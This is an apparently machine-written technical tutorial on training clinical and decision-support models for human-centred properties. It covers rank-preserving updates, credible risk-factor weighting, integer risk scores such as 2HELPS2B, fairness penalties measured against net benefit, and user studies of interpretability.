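A clinical risk model estimates a patient's probability of an outcome such as dying in hospital or catching an infection there. Such a model may need several human-centred properties at once. Doctors get used to how it ranks patients, compare its explanations with what they know, and sometimes have to work out a score by hand. They also use its estimates to help decide whom to treat, so its errors can harm some groups of patients more than others.

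### Updates that keep patients in order

The compatibility score measures how many of the old model's correct yes-or-no answers the updated model also gets right. But doctors often use risk estimates without a fixed cut-off. In an emergency department, for instance, the decision to admit a patient can depend on how many others are waiting.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore measure whether an update keeps patients in the right order. They take every pair of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death, and the other did not. A model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. Rank-based compatibility is then

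$$C^R=\frac{\text{number of pairs both models rank correctly}}{\text{number of pairs the old model ranks correctly}}$$

The AUROC is the share of all such pairs that a model ranks correctly, so $C^R$ relates to AUROC as the compatibility score relates to accuracy. The paper compares the two scores on eleven patients, who form 30 pairs:

| | Old model correct | New model correct | Both correct | Score |
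|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (of 11) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Pairs (of 30) | 26 | 28 | 25 | 25/26 = 0.96 |

In another of the paper's examples, both models rank every patient perfectly, so $C^R$ is 1. The compatibility score for the same update can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending only on the new model's threshold.

If the new model's AUROC, $A_2$, is at least as high as the old one's, $A_1$, then

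$$C^R\ \ge\ \frac{A_1+A_2-1}{A_1}$$

This is the bound for the compatibility score with AUROC in place of accuracy. For the eleven patients it is 24/26. The update kept 25 of the 26 pairs, so its score of 0.96 was only one pair above the worst possible result.

For training, Ötles and colleagues replace the count of pairs with a smooth function of $d$, the risk of the patient who had the outcome minus the risk of the one who did not:

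$$\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sd}}$$

The number $s$ sets how steep the function is. With $s=10$, a pair in the right order by 0.1 counts as 0.73, and a pair in the wrong order by 0.1 counts as 0.27. The surrogate for $C^R$ and the training loss are

$$\tilde C^R=\frac{\sum\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)}{\sum\sigma(d_1)},\qquad \alpha L+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\tilde C^R)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences under the old and new models, the sums run over all pairs, $L$ is the log loss, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

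The old model does not change during training, so $\sigma(d_1)$ is a fixed weight on each pair, like the weight on each example in Bansal and colleagues' new-error penalty. The surrogate never rewards the new model for copying a wrong order, which probably helps keep AUROC high. But the surrogate depends only on differences between risks, so adding five percentage points to everyone's risk leaves it unchanged. Only the log loss keeps the estimates calibrated, which is a reason not to set $\alpha$ close to zero.

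Ötles and colleagues tested the loss on 8,577 patients from MIMIC-III. All the models were logistic regressions that predicted death in hospital from data collected in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The team used 1,000 patients to develop the old model, 5,000 others to develop the new one, and the remaining 2,577 to compare them.

For each old model they also trained 150 ordinary updates, by resampling or reshuffling the data and varying the regularisation. They chose the best of these on validation data by a weighted average of AUROC and $C^R$, and used the same rule to choose among the updates trained with the new loss. They repeated the test on 40 random splits, with all 121 combinations of 11 values of $\alpha$ and 11 weights in the selection rule.

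With both weights at 0.5, the new loss raised $C^R$ from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The new model thus misranked 3.4% of the pairs that the old one had ranked correctly, instead of 5.3%. AUROC changed by −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011). In 57 of the 121 settings, $C^R$ improved significantly without a significant loss of AUROC.

AUROC may have fallen even though no significant loss was found, since the interval above includes a drop of 0.03 and average AUROC fell in more than half of the settings. There is stronger evidence that ordinary retraining offers little choice, because the 150 ordinary updates covered only part of the possible range of $C^R$ and none reached the highest values.

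No clinicians took part in the study, and nobody yet knows what value of $C^R$ counts as good. Ötles and colleagues suggest using the compatibility score for alerts, such as sepsis warnings, and $C^R$ where staff compare patients with one another. The $C^R$ measure ignores pairs with the same outcome, so two patients who both survive can swap places without affecting it, although a doctor might well notice the change. It is also an average over pairs, so it does not show which patients move, which is the question in the title of *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026).

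Some clinical models change on a schedule. Ötles and colleagues mention that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, updates its prostate-cancer models every year. Tanner (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model*, describes a procedure for regularly updating a cystic fibrosis model, which also ensures that someone frequently reviews its performance on new data. Such a review could easily include $C^R$, because it requires only the two models' risk estimates and the patients' outcomes.

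### Favouring risk factors that doctors already know

Many inputs in medical records are correlated. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1, or lasso) shortens a model by keeping only some of these inputs, but it may keep one that merely accompanies the illness and drop the risk factor that doctors know. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) argues that doctors may then distrust the model even though they can read it. The paper calls a linear model credible if it favours known risk factors among correlated inputs and predicts about as well as other models.

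Experts first mark the known risk factors. Let $K$ be the square root of the sum of squared weights on the marked inputs, and $U$ the sum of absolute weights on all the others. Training then minimises

$$L(w)+\lambda\left(U+\sqrt{U^2+K^2}\right)$$

Suppose two inputs are identical in the data, only one is a known factor, and the best predictions require the two weights to add up to 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the known factor, 1.21 if it is split equally, and 2 if it is all on the other input. The lasso penalty is 1 in all three cases, so it doesn't favour any of them. If both inputs are known factors, an equal split has the lowest penalty (0.71), so the model keeps both.

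A simpler penalty, such as $\tfrac12K^2+U$, favours known factors only when their weights are small, because the squared term grows quickly. If the weights of the two inputs have to add up to 3, this penalty is lowest with 1 on the known factor and 2 on the other. Wang and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because doubling every weight exactly doubles the penalty, so how strongly it favours known factors does not depend on how large the weights are.

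They tested it on two tasks. The first was to predict each day which patients in a large US hospital would develop an infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The data covered 143,602 stays, 1.09% of them with an infection. Of the 4,739 inputs, 264 were known risk factors. The second task was to predict death in hospital for 4,000 intensive-care patients from 130 inputs. Sixteen of these counted as known risk factors because they were age or part of an established severity score.

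The table also gives average precision, which is high when the known factors rank near the top of the inputs ordered by weight. A random order would score about 0.06 for infection and 0.12 for death.

| Model | Infection: AUROC | Infection: average precision | Death: AUROC | Death: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Lasso, lower penalty on known factors | 0.764 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.300 |
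| Credible-model penalty | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Credible-model penalty, random marks | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |
| Known factors only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |

The penalty made known risk factors rank much higher, with little loss of AUROC. The infection model was also sparser than the lasso, with 98% of its weights close to zero compared with 86%. A model using only the known factors predicted infection poorly, so experts' lists cannot replace the rest of the record.

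Wang and colleagues marked inputs at random to test what happens when the experts are wrong. AUROC fell only slightly, which suggests that training on the data can compensate for incorrect marks. For deaths, however, random marks gave almost as high an average precision as the experts' marks. The researchers suspect that this is because the inputs are strongly correlated. This makes it hard to attribute the average precision of 0.671 to the experts' knowledge, so the infection result is better evidence that their knowledge helps.

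Average precision measures agreement with a list, not whether doctors trust the model or use it well. The penalty depends only on the size of each weight, so a model could still give a known risk factor a protective weight unless the developer added a monotonicity constraint.

### Scores that doctors can add up by hand

Doctors have long used risk scores that need no computer. The CHADS₂ score for stroke, for example, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A panel of experts chose its items and points. Developers who build a score from data usually train a logistic regression and round its weights, but both common ways of rounding can make the score worse.

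Rounding weights to the nearest whole number removes weak factors. Six factors with weights of 0.4 together multiply the odds of the outcome by 11, but each rounds to zero. Many developers therefore first multiply all the weights so that the largest is 5. Weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 become 5, 2 and 1, which keeps patients in the same order of risk but exaggerates their risks. For example, a patient whose score rises from 1 to 5 has their predicted risk raised from 73% to 99.3%.

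Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, make whole numbers part of the training problem:

$$\min_w\;L(w)+C_0\lVert w\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\in\{-5,\dots,5\},\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le R$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of items with non-zero points and $R$ is the maximum number of items allowed. With this limit, the developer can set the penalty per item, $C_0$, close to zero. The method, RiskSLIM, can also enforce other constraints, such as that the score may include "male" or "female" but not both, or that one group's rate of positive predictions must be at least 80% of another's.

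When models could use at most five items, RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of six public datasets and the best AUROC on five, counting ties. It differed most from rescaling and rounding in calibration. In predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.4 percentage points with RiskSLIM and 24.2 with rescaling, although the AUROCs were almost equal (0.699 and 0.692).

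With Massachusetts General Hospital, the researchers built a score for seizures in intensive care. Doctors there monitor the brain's electrical activity by electroencephalography (EEG) and use a patient's risk to decide on further monitoring and medication. The data were 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 inputs, and a seizure followed within 24 hours in 12.5% of cases. The resulting score, called 2HELPS2B, has six items:

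| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns (lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta or bilateral periodic discharges) | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
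|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges has a score of 3 and a predicted risk of 50%. The model calculates risk with the logistic formula $1/(1+e^{3-\text{score}})$, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the AUROC was 0.819 and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.7 percentage points.

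The doctors then asked for a score that was quicker to use, with at most four items and several rules about which EEG measurements could appear together. RiskSLIM reached an AUROC of 0.801 under these rules. Ordinary rounding could not produce a score that met them. The researchers also built improved rounding methods, which convert 1,100 logistic regressions into scores and keep the best one that meets the rules, but none had an AUROC much above 0.75.

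On the same data, a logistic regression with 26 inputs, decimal weights and no rules about EEG measurements had an AUROC of 0.845, about 0.04 higher than the score that doctors can add up in their heads. A version of the score with five items reached 0.816, but the doctors judged that the gain did not justify the extra time needed to check the fifth item. These figures come from existing recordings, so they do not show whether patients fare better when doctors use the score.

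Point scores also complicate later updates, because many patients have the same total and the formula for $C^R$ counts a tied pair as ranked incorrectly. If two patients had 1 and 2 points and an update gives them 1 point each, a correctly ranked pair can become incorrect even though the patients' order was not reversed. A hospital that replaces a six-item score with a four-item one is likely to see some pairs change in this way.

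### How the solver proves that a score is optimal

When a short risk score predicts badly, the developer needs to know whether the constraints are too strict or the search missed a better score. The developer can find out with RiskSLIM because it calculates a lower bound on the objective value of any permitted score.

The log loss of a linear model is convex, so a tangent line never rises above its graph. The solver draws a tangent line at each score it tries. Taking the highest line at each point gives a simplified loss that is never greater than the true one. The minimum of this simplified loss over the permitted whole numbers is the lower bound.

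Suppose a score has a single item worth 0 to 5 points, with a loss of $(w-2.4)^2+1$ and no price per item. The solver starts at 0 and always moves to the lowest point of the simplified loss:

| Points tried | True loss | Best loss so far | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.76 | 6.76 | −17.24 |
| 5 | 7.76 | 6.76 | −2.84 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

After four attempts, the best loss equals the lower bound, which proves that 2 points is the best choice even though the solver never tried 1 or 4. The optimality gap is the difference between the last two columns divided by the best loss. A gap of zero proves that no permitted score has a lower loss on the training data.

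With many items, the lowest point of the simplified loss becomes hard to find. On artificial data with 20 inputs, this basic method slowed almost to a halt after 85 lines and still had a large gap after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version temporarily allows fractional points, which makes each step easy. If the best value for an item is 2.4, it splits the search into scores that give that item at most 2 points and scores that give it at least 3. It discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best score found so far. On the same data, it found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

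The four-item seizure score has a gap of zero, so no other score that satisfies the doctors' rules has a lower training loss. The researchers could therefore attribute the drop in performance to the rules. The gap does not always reach zero. For a dataset of spam emails, it was still 28% after the 20 minutes allowed. The gap also applies only to the training data, although scores this simple usually perform about as well on new patients from the same population.

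### What fairness penalties cost each group

A risk score may work less well for some patients than for others, even if it is short, credible and optimal. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) added fairness penalties to neural networks for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The data came from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), US insurance claims (about 8.1 million) and MIMIC-III (26,170). The outcomes included death, a long hospital stay and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were age, sex and, where recorded, race and ethnicity.

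Their simplest penalty for demographic parity has the form

$$L(w)+\lambda\sum_k(\bar p_k-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average prediction for group $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average for everyone. (In training they applied it to the logarithms of the predicted risks.) Calculating the same penalty separately for patients with and without the outcome targets equalised odds. Using only those with the outcome targets equal opportunity, a weaker criterion. A second version of each penalty compares the whole distribution of predictions instead of the averages.

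As with income in the Adult data, demographic parity conflicts with accurate predictions when groups differ in risk. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89, so equal average predictions would overstate the risk for younger patients, understate it for older ones, or both.

The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted. But with few exceptions, strengthening a penalty for equalised odds or equal opportunity lowered AUROC for every group, and calibration within groups generally got worse too. This is an extreme form of levelling down, since predictions also got worse for the worse-off groups the penalties were meant to help. For readmission, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty even increased the difference between men and women, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

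The effects of the demographic-parity penalties varied more, and the model's performance improved for some groups. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.77 or more for the other groups. A demographic-parity penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients to 0.69. The test set was a random tenth of the data, so it probably contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, which is too few to make a difference of 0.03 convincing.

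Pfohl and colleagues point out that results obtained with fixed penalties may overstate how much performance must be given up for fairness. Constraints of the kind Cotter and colleagues developed might achieve the same fairness with a smaller loss of performance, but the study did not test them. Their more basic objection to all such methods is that a fairness criterion compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect unequal care, and that equal error rates do not show that the resulting treatment helps anyone. They recommend judging a model by the effects of the treatment it triggers, involving patients' representatives in its design, and being prepared not to use a model at all.

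### Judging fairness by net benefit

Net benefit is a measure that brings treatment into the calculation. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose risk is at least $t$. With $n$ patients,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{treated patients who needed it}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{treated patients who did not}}{n}$$

A threshold of 10% implies that treating nine patients unnecessarily is as bad as missing one who needed treatment. If a model leads doctors to treat 60 of 1,000 patients correctly and 180 unnecessarily, the net benefit is $0.060-0.180/9=0.040$, the same as if they treated 40 correctly and none unnecessarily.

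Equalising error rates can lower a group's net benefit. Suppose it means raising one group's threshold from 10% to 20%, and that 70 of the group's 1,000 members have risks between those values. If ten of these 70 need treatment, the group loses 0.010 in net benefit because they go untreated, and gains only $0.060/9 \approx 0.007$ because the other 60 avoid unnecessary treatment. As long as the estimates are calibrated and treatment helps and harms everyone equally, any move away from the best threshold lowers the group's net benefit.

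*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, describes a later study that used this measure. Pfohl and others (2022) compared training aimed at the worst-off group with ordinary training followed by adjusting the thresholds. Building fairness into the training objective typically brought no greater net benefit, and the researchers advised adjusting thresholds instead. Cruz and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for equalised odds on census data.

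A developer can also train a model directly for net benefit. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth approximation of net benefit that can serve as the training loss. Such a loss ties the model to particular thresholds, so the model may rank patients less well around other thresholds. This matters if a hospital later changes its threshold or its doctors use several.

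For equity, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes calculating each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced, and trying to raise the lowest. If there is enough treatment for everyone above the best threshold, raising the lowest need not conflict with maximising the total, because the hospital can use whichever model works best for each group.

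When treatment is scarce, the hospital has to raise the treatment threshold for at least some patients. Keeping the threshold closer to the best value for an underserved group helps that group but can lower the total benefit across all patients. The paper suggests plotting the choices for which no alternative gives both more total benefit and more benefit to the group that benefits least. The plot shows the trade-off, but the hospital still has to decide how much total benefit to give up for that group.

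## Setting the weights and testing the result with people

Training for a human-centred property always leaves someone a number to choose, such as a penalty weight, a limit on the gap between groups, or the amount of total benefit to give up. A developer can choose it in five steps:

1. Train models with a range of penalty weights, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, or with a range of limits. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, because chance alone changes some answers.
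2. Plot each model's accuracy against the property on validation data, using the true measure of the property instead of the surrogate.
3. Discard dominated models. A model is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
4. Estimate the cost of each kind of error, and keep the model with the lowest total.
5. Measure that model on fresh test data, then try it with people doing the real task.

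The first improvements in a property often reduce accuracy only slightly. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies classifiers that predict from concepts people can name, but can also use a side channel people cannot read. A penalty discourages use of the side channel. On a collection of face photographs, the most accurate models of one type reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

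With little data, noise can hide the trade-off. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) uses data on 812 patients and a penalty that pulls a neural network towards a simpler model of five-year survival. If a developer held out a fifth of the patients for testing, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Most differences in accuracy between neighbouring penalty weights would be smaller than that.

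### Choosing between two updates

In an invented example, an old model gets 8,500 of 10,000 validation cases right, and training with three different weights on the penalty for new errors produces three updated models. Familiar errors are those the old model also made.

| Model | Accuracy | Compatibility score | New errors | Familiar errors | Cost if a new error counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
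| Update A | 90% | 0.92 | 680 | 320 | 2,360 |
| Update B | 89.5% | 0.96 | 340 | 710 | 1,730 |
| Update C | 89% | 0.95 | 425 | 675 | 1,950 |
| Old model | 85% | – | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

B dominates C, so C drops out. If a new error costs $r$ times as much as a familiar one, the total cost is

$$\text{all errors}+(r-1)\times\text{new errors}$$

B makes 50 more errors than A in total but 340 fewer new ones. If a new error counts $r$ times as much as any other error, the two tie when $340(r-1)=50$, or $r\approx1.15$. B has the lower weighted error total at any higher $r$.

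But at a ratio of 3, keeping the old model has a lower cost than either update. B has the lowest cost only when $r$ is between about 1.15 and 2.32. A developer who is confident that the ratio is 3 should continue the sweep with heavier penalties. An update with 88% accuracy and a compatibility score of 0.99 would make 85 new errors and 1,115 familiar ones, at a cost of 1,370.

The ratio also falls as users learn the new errors. If new errors cost three times as much as familiar ones for the first three months of a year and the same after that, the average ratio is 1.5. B then costs 1,220, compared with 1,340 for A and 1,500 for the old model.

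If there are 1,000 cases that only one of A and B gets right, the 95% margin on the difference in total errors is about 62, so A's lead of 50 could be due to sampling noise. The difference of 340 in new errors is far too large for that.

Developers have to learn how harmful each error is from the people who will live with it. Nushi and colleagues recommend estimating this through user research or a pilot study before release. They add that missing a disease can do far more harm than a false alarm, so a developer may need to count each type of new error separately. If the harm differs between customers, the developer can offer several versions of the model but then has to maintain them all.

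### Training for several properties at once

The terms in a loss rarely have the same scale. Suppose the log loss is 0.3, the average path length of a tree that mimics the model is 20, and the squared gap between two groups' approval rates is 0.01. With equal weights, shortening the average path by one question lowers the total more than reducing both other terms to zero. Dividing each term by its value for an ordinary model puts them on a common scale. But gradient descent responds to each term's gradient, so the developer should also record the size of those gradients during training.

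The number of runs also grows quickly with each added penalty. Trying every combination of six weights for each of three penalties takes 216 runs, not counting repeats. Constraints with Lagrange multipliers avoid much of this search.

Removing one term at a time shows which terms conflict. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) did this with a five-term loss for an image classifier that produces a mask of the regions it relies on. The classifier was most accurate without the sparsity term, but its masks were then almost uniformly white and explained nothing. The smoothness term improved both accuracy and the masks, so not every added term involves a trade-off.

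#### Compatibility with an unfair old model

The penalty on new errors gives extra weight to examples the old model got right, so the update gives less weight per example, on average, to groups the old model served worse. If the old model was right for 90% of one group and 60% of another, the average weight with $\lambda=1$ is 1.9 in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, measured how compatibility and fairness interact. In one test, a network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The researchers trained an old model on 40% of the data, either in the ordinary way or fairly, which here means aiming at the group with the highest loss. They then added the rest of one group's data and trained an update. One of their methods compares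 each group with its own past:

$$\min_h\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\,\bigl(L_g(h)-L_g(h_1)\bigr)$$

Here $L_g(h)$ is the new model's loss on group $g$, and $L_g(h_1)$ is the old model's. The weights $q_g$ add up to 1, have a minimum value, and shift towards the group that has improved least. The table shows the largest drop and the largest gain in accuracy for any group, in percentage points, averaged over the choice of which group's data to add.

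| Old model | Update | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (worst group 37% accurate) | Ordinary | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary | Compared with each group's past | 1.5 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary | Fair | 7.9 | 53.1 |
| Fair (worst group 90% accurate) | Ordinary | 48.3 | 5.5 |
| Fair | Compared with each group's past | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Fair | Fair | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Protecting each group's past accuracy worked well when the old model was fair. When the old model was unfair, it reduced the largest loss from 7.9 points to 1.5 but also cut the largest gain by more than half. An ordinary update of the fair model was the worst choice because it removed almost all of the fairness. Adding data from only one group is an extreme test, so routine updates should have smaller effects.

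Bertran and colleagues also tried protecting every individual example. This did little better than ordinary training, apparently because avoiding new errors on the training examples did not prevent them on unseen examples.

#### Limits that no model can meet

Limits that can each be met separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose an old model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A lender wants an update whose approval rates differ by at most five points, and which changes at most 5% of the decisions in each group. Narrowing the gap from 20 points to five requires 15 points of change, but the second limit allows only five points in each group, or ten in total, so no amount of training can meet both limits. The lender has to allow changes to at least 7.5% of decisions in each group, or accept a gap of ten points.

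If the multipliers keep rising during training, removing one limit at a time shows which limits conflict. The organisation can then decide openly which one to loosen.

#### Agreeing with people and correcting them

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, describe a conflict between two properties that both seem helpful. Like Mahmood and colleagues, they assume that people decide alone when they are confident. But they assume that when people are unsure, they follow the model only with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident.

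Suppose people are wrong on 40% of the cases they are unsure about. One model is wrong on 10% of these cases but disagrees with people on 30% of the cases they are confident about. People follow it 70% of the time, so the team is wrong on $0.7\times10\%+0.3\times40\%=19\%$ of the unsure cases. A second model is wrong on 15% of the unsure cases but disagrees with people on only 5% of the confident ones. People follow it 95% of the time, so the team's error falls to 16.25%. Changing the weights on accuracy and agreement only trades one for the other within a single model.

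Amin and colleagues therefore train one model for each goal and choose between them case by case. In the example, the team's error would fall to 11.5%. On a benchmark built from recorded human accuracy and confidence, their system raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary model and 6% over a single model trained for the team's result. Nobody made decisions with the system, so these gains depend on how people were assumed to behave. The method also trains one model to agree with people even when they are confidently wrong, which removes a chance to correct them.

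### Whether people use a simple model better

Researchers penalise tree length and limit the number of inputs on the assumption that people make better use of a model they can follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

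People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions followed those. People would have made better estimates by following either model exactly.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms.

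Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. Their participants were lay people pricing homes in one neighbourhood, and experts might do better. The visible weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would misprice. A simple model may therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for faults than to a user making one decision after another.

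A test can also mislead if it uses the wrong task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanations of their fat content. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, a common substitute for a real task. In the second, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations.

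| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when judging the meal | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed when people did the real task, and they preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching errors. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results. People judged 74% of the meals correctly with explanations, 68% with only the AI's answer, and 46% without the AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so even with explanations people did no better than the AI.

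### Putting people inside the search

If a formula is an unreliable guide to what people find easy, a developer can measure people directly while searching for a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this for decision trees:

1. They trained 500 varied trees for each dataset and considered only those above an accuracy threshold, such as 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.
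2. They asked people to work out one tree's predictions for eight cases, and recorded the average time per answer.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimated the time for every untested tree from its similarity to the tested ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
4. They next tested the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds.

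Subtracting the uncertainty makes the search try unfamiliar trees. If one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6, the search tests the second one next because 22 − 6 = 16 is less than 20 − 2 = 18.

Response times fell over the ten rounds. The search ended with trees that had few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and trees that used few inputs for the census data on income. A developer who had penalised path length in both cases might therefore have picked the wrong income model. In simulations, measuring the right quantity on a few cases led to better models than measuring the wrong quantity precisely.

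The evidence from people is weak, since only seven machine-learning researchers took part in the test on the income data and nine in the test on the mushroom data, and the differences were not statistically significant. The income search alone needed about 560 timed answers. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two quite different trees had average times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, a difference smaller than the standard errors of two to three seconds. A full search with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000, which a hospital could easily afford but is a lot to spend on a routine update.

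Timing people as they reproduce a model's predictions is also the kind of substitute task that Buçinca and colleagues warn about. Lage and colleagues point out that the same search could instead use people's success at detecting errors or making joint decisions. When even a small study is too expensive, Nushi and colleagues suggest asking annotators to judge a sample of the data to check whether the formula agrees with what people consider good.

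### User tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent user tests mostly vary what a model shows people, and few compare models trained with and without a particular penalty. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes close to such a comparison. It tested concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict named concepts and base the final answer on them, so users can correct a concept and see the answer change. Experts made fewer corrections as they gained experience, and people corrected more concepts when the model was inaccurate. This is consistent with users learning how the models behaved, though some may have lost interest. Participants also reported giving little weight to the models' predictions.

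Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, adapted interpretable models of similar accuracy to individual users. People in both groups of their study reported understanding the models well, so these reports are little evidence that personalisation helped. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes its test of sparse models as the first known study of how users perceive models that are interpretable by design, which suggests that such tests are rare.

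The evidence about confidence is better. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A 0.2 increase in the AUROC of that confidence was associated with a gain of about four percentage points in joint accuracy, relative to the better of the person and the AI.

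Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. The AI's confidence was calibrated but could still be poorly aligned with people's confidence, so that a card that both the person and the AI rated more likely to be red than another was in fact less likely to be red. When people's first guess was wrong, those with a better-aligned AI switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, which no developer can do. Adjusting the AI's confidence after training, without changing how the cards were chosen, gained only about two points.

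A developer's own test should include people working alone and the model working alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results and argues that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate, depending on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. The test also needs enough cases that the model gets wrong, since those are the cases where interpretability and predictable errors should help. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 75% to 80% takes roughly 1,100 independent decisions with each version. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so 45 people making 25 decisions each would be a minimum.

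### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The penalty is too weak | The property is no better than in ordinary models trained with different seeds |
| The penalty is too strong | The model gives nearly everyone the same prediction |
| The surrogate no longer tracks the property | The surrogate improves but the true count does not |
| No model can meet the limits | Multipliers keep rising while violations stay constant |
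| The model has overfitted a constraint | It meets the limit in training and breaks it on new data |
| The update preserves an old unfairness | Compatibility is high, but few errors disappear in the group the old model served worst |
| Training has levelled down | The gap between groups shrinks and no group's results improve |
| Only the explanation has changed | Changing the suspect input still changes the prediction |
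| The formula misses what people need | The measured property improves, but people catch no more of the model's mistakes |
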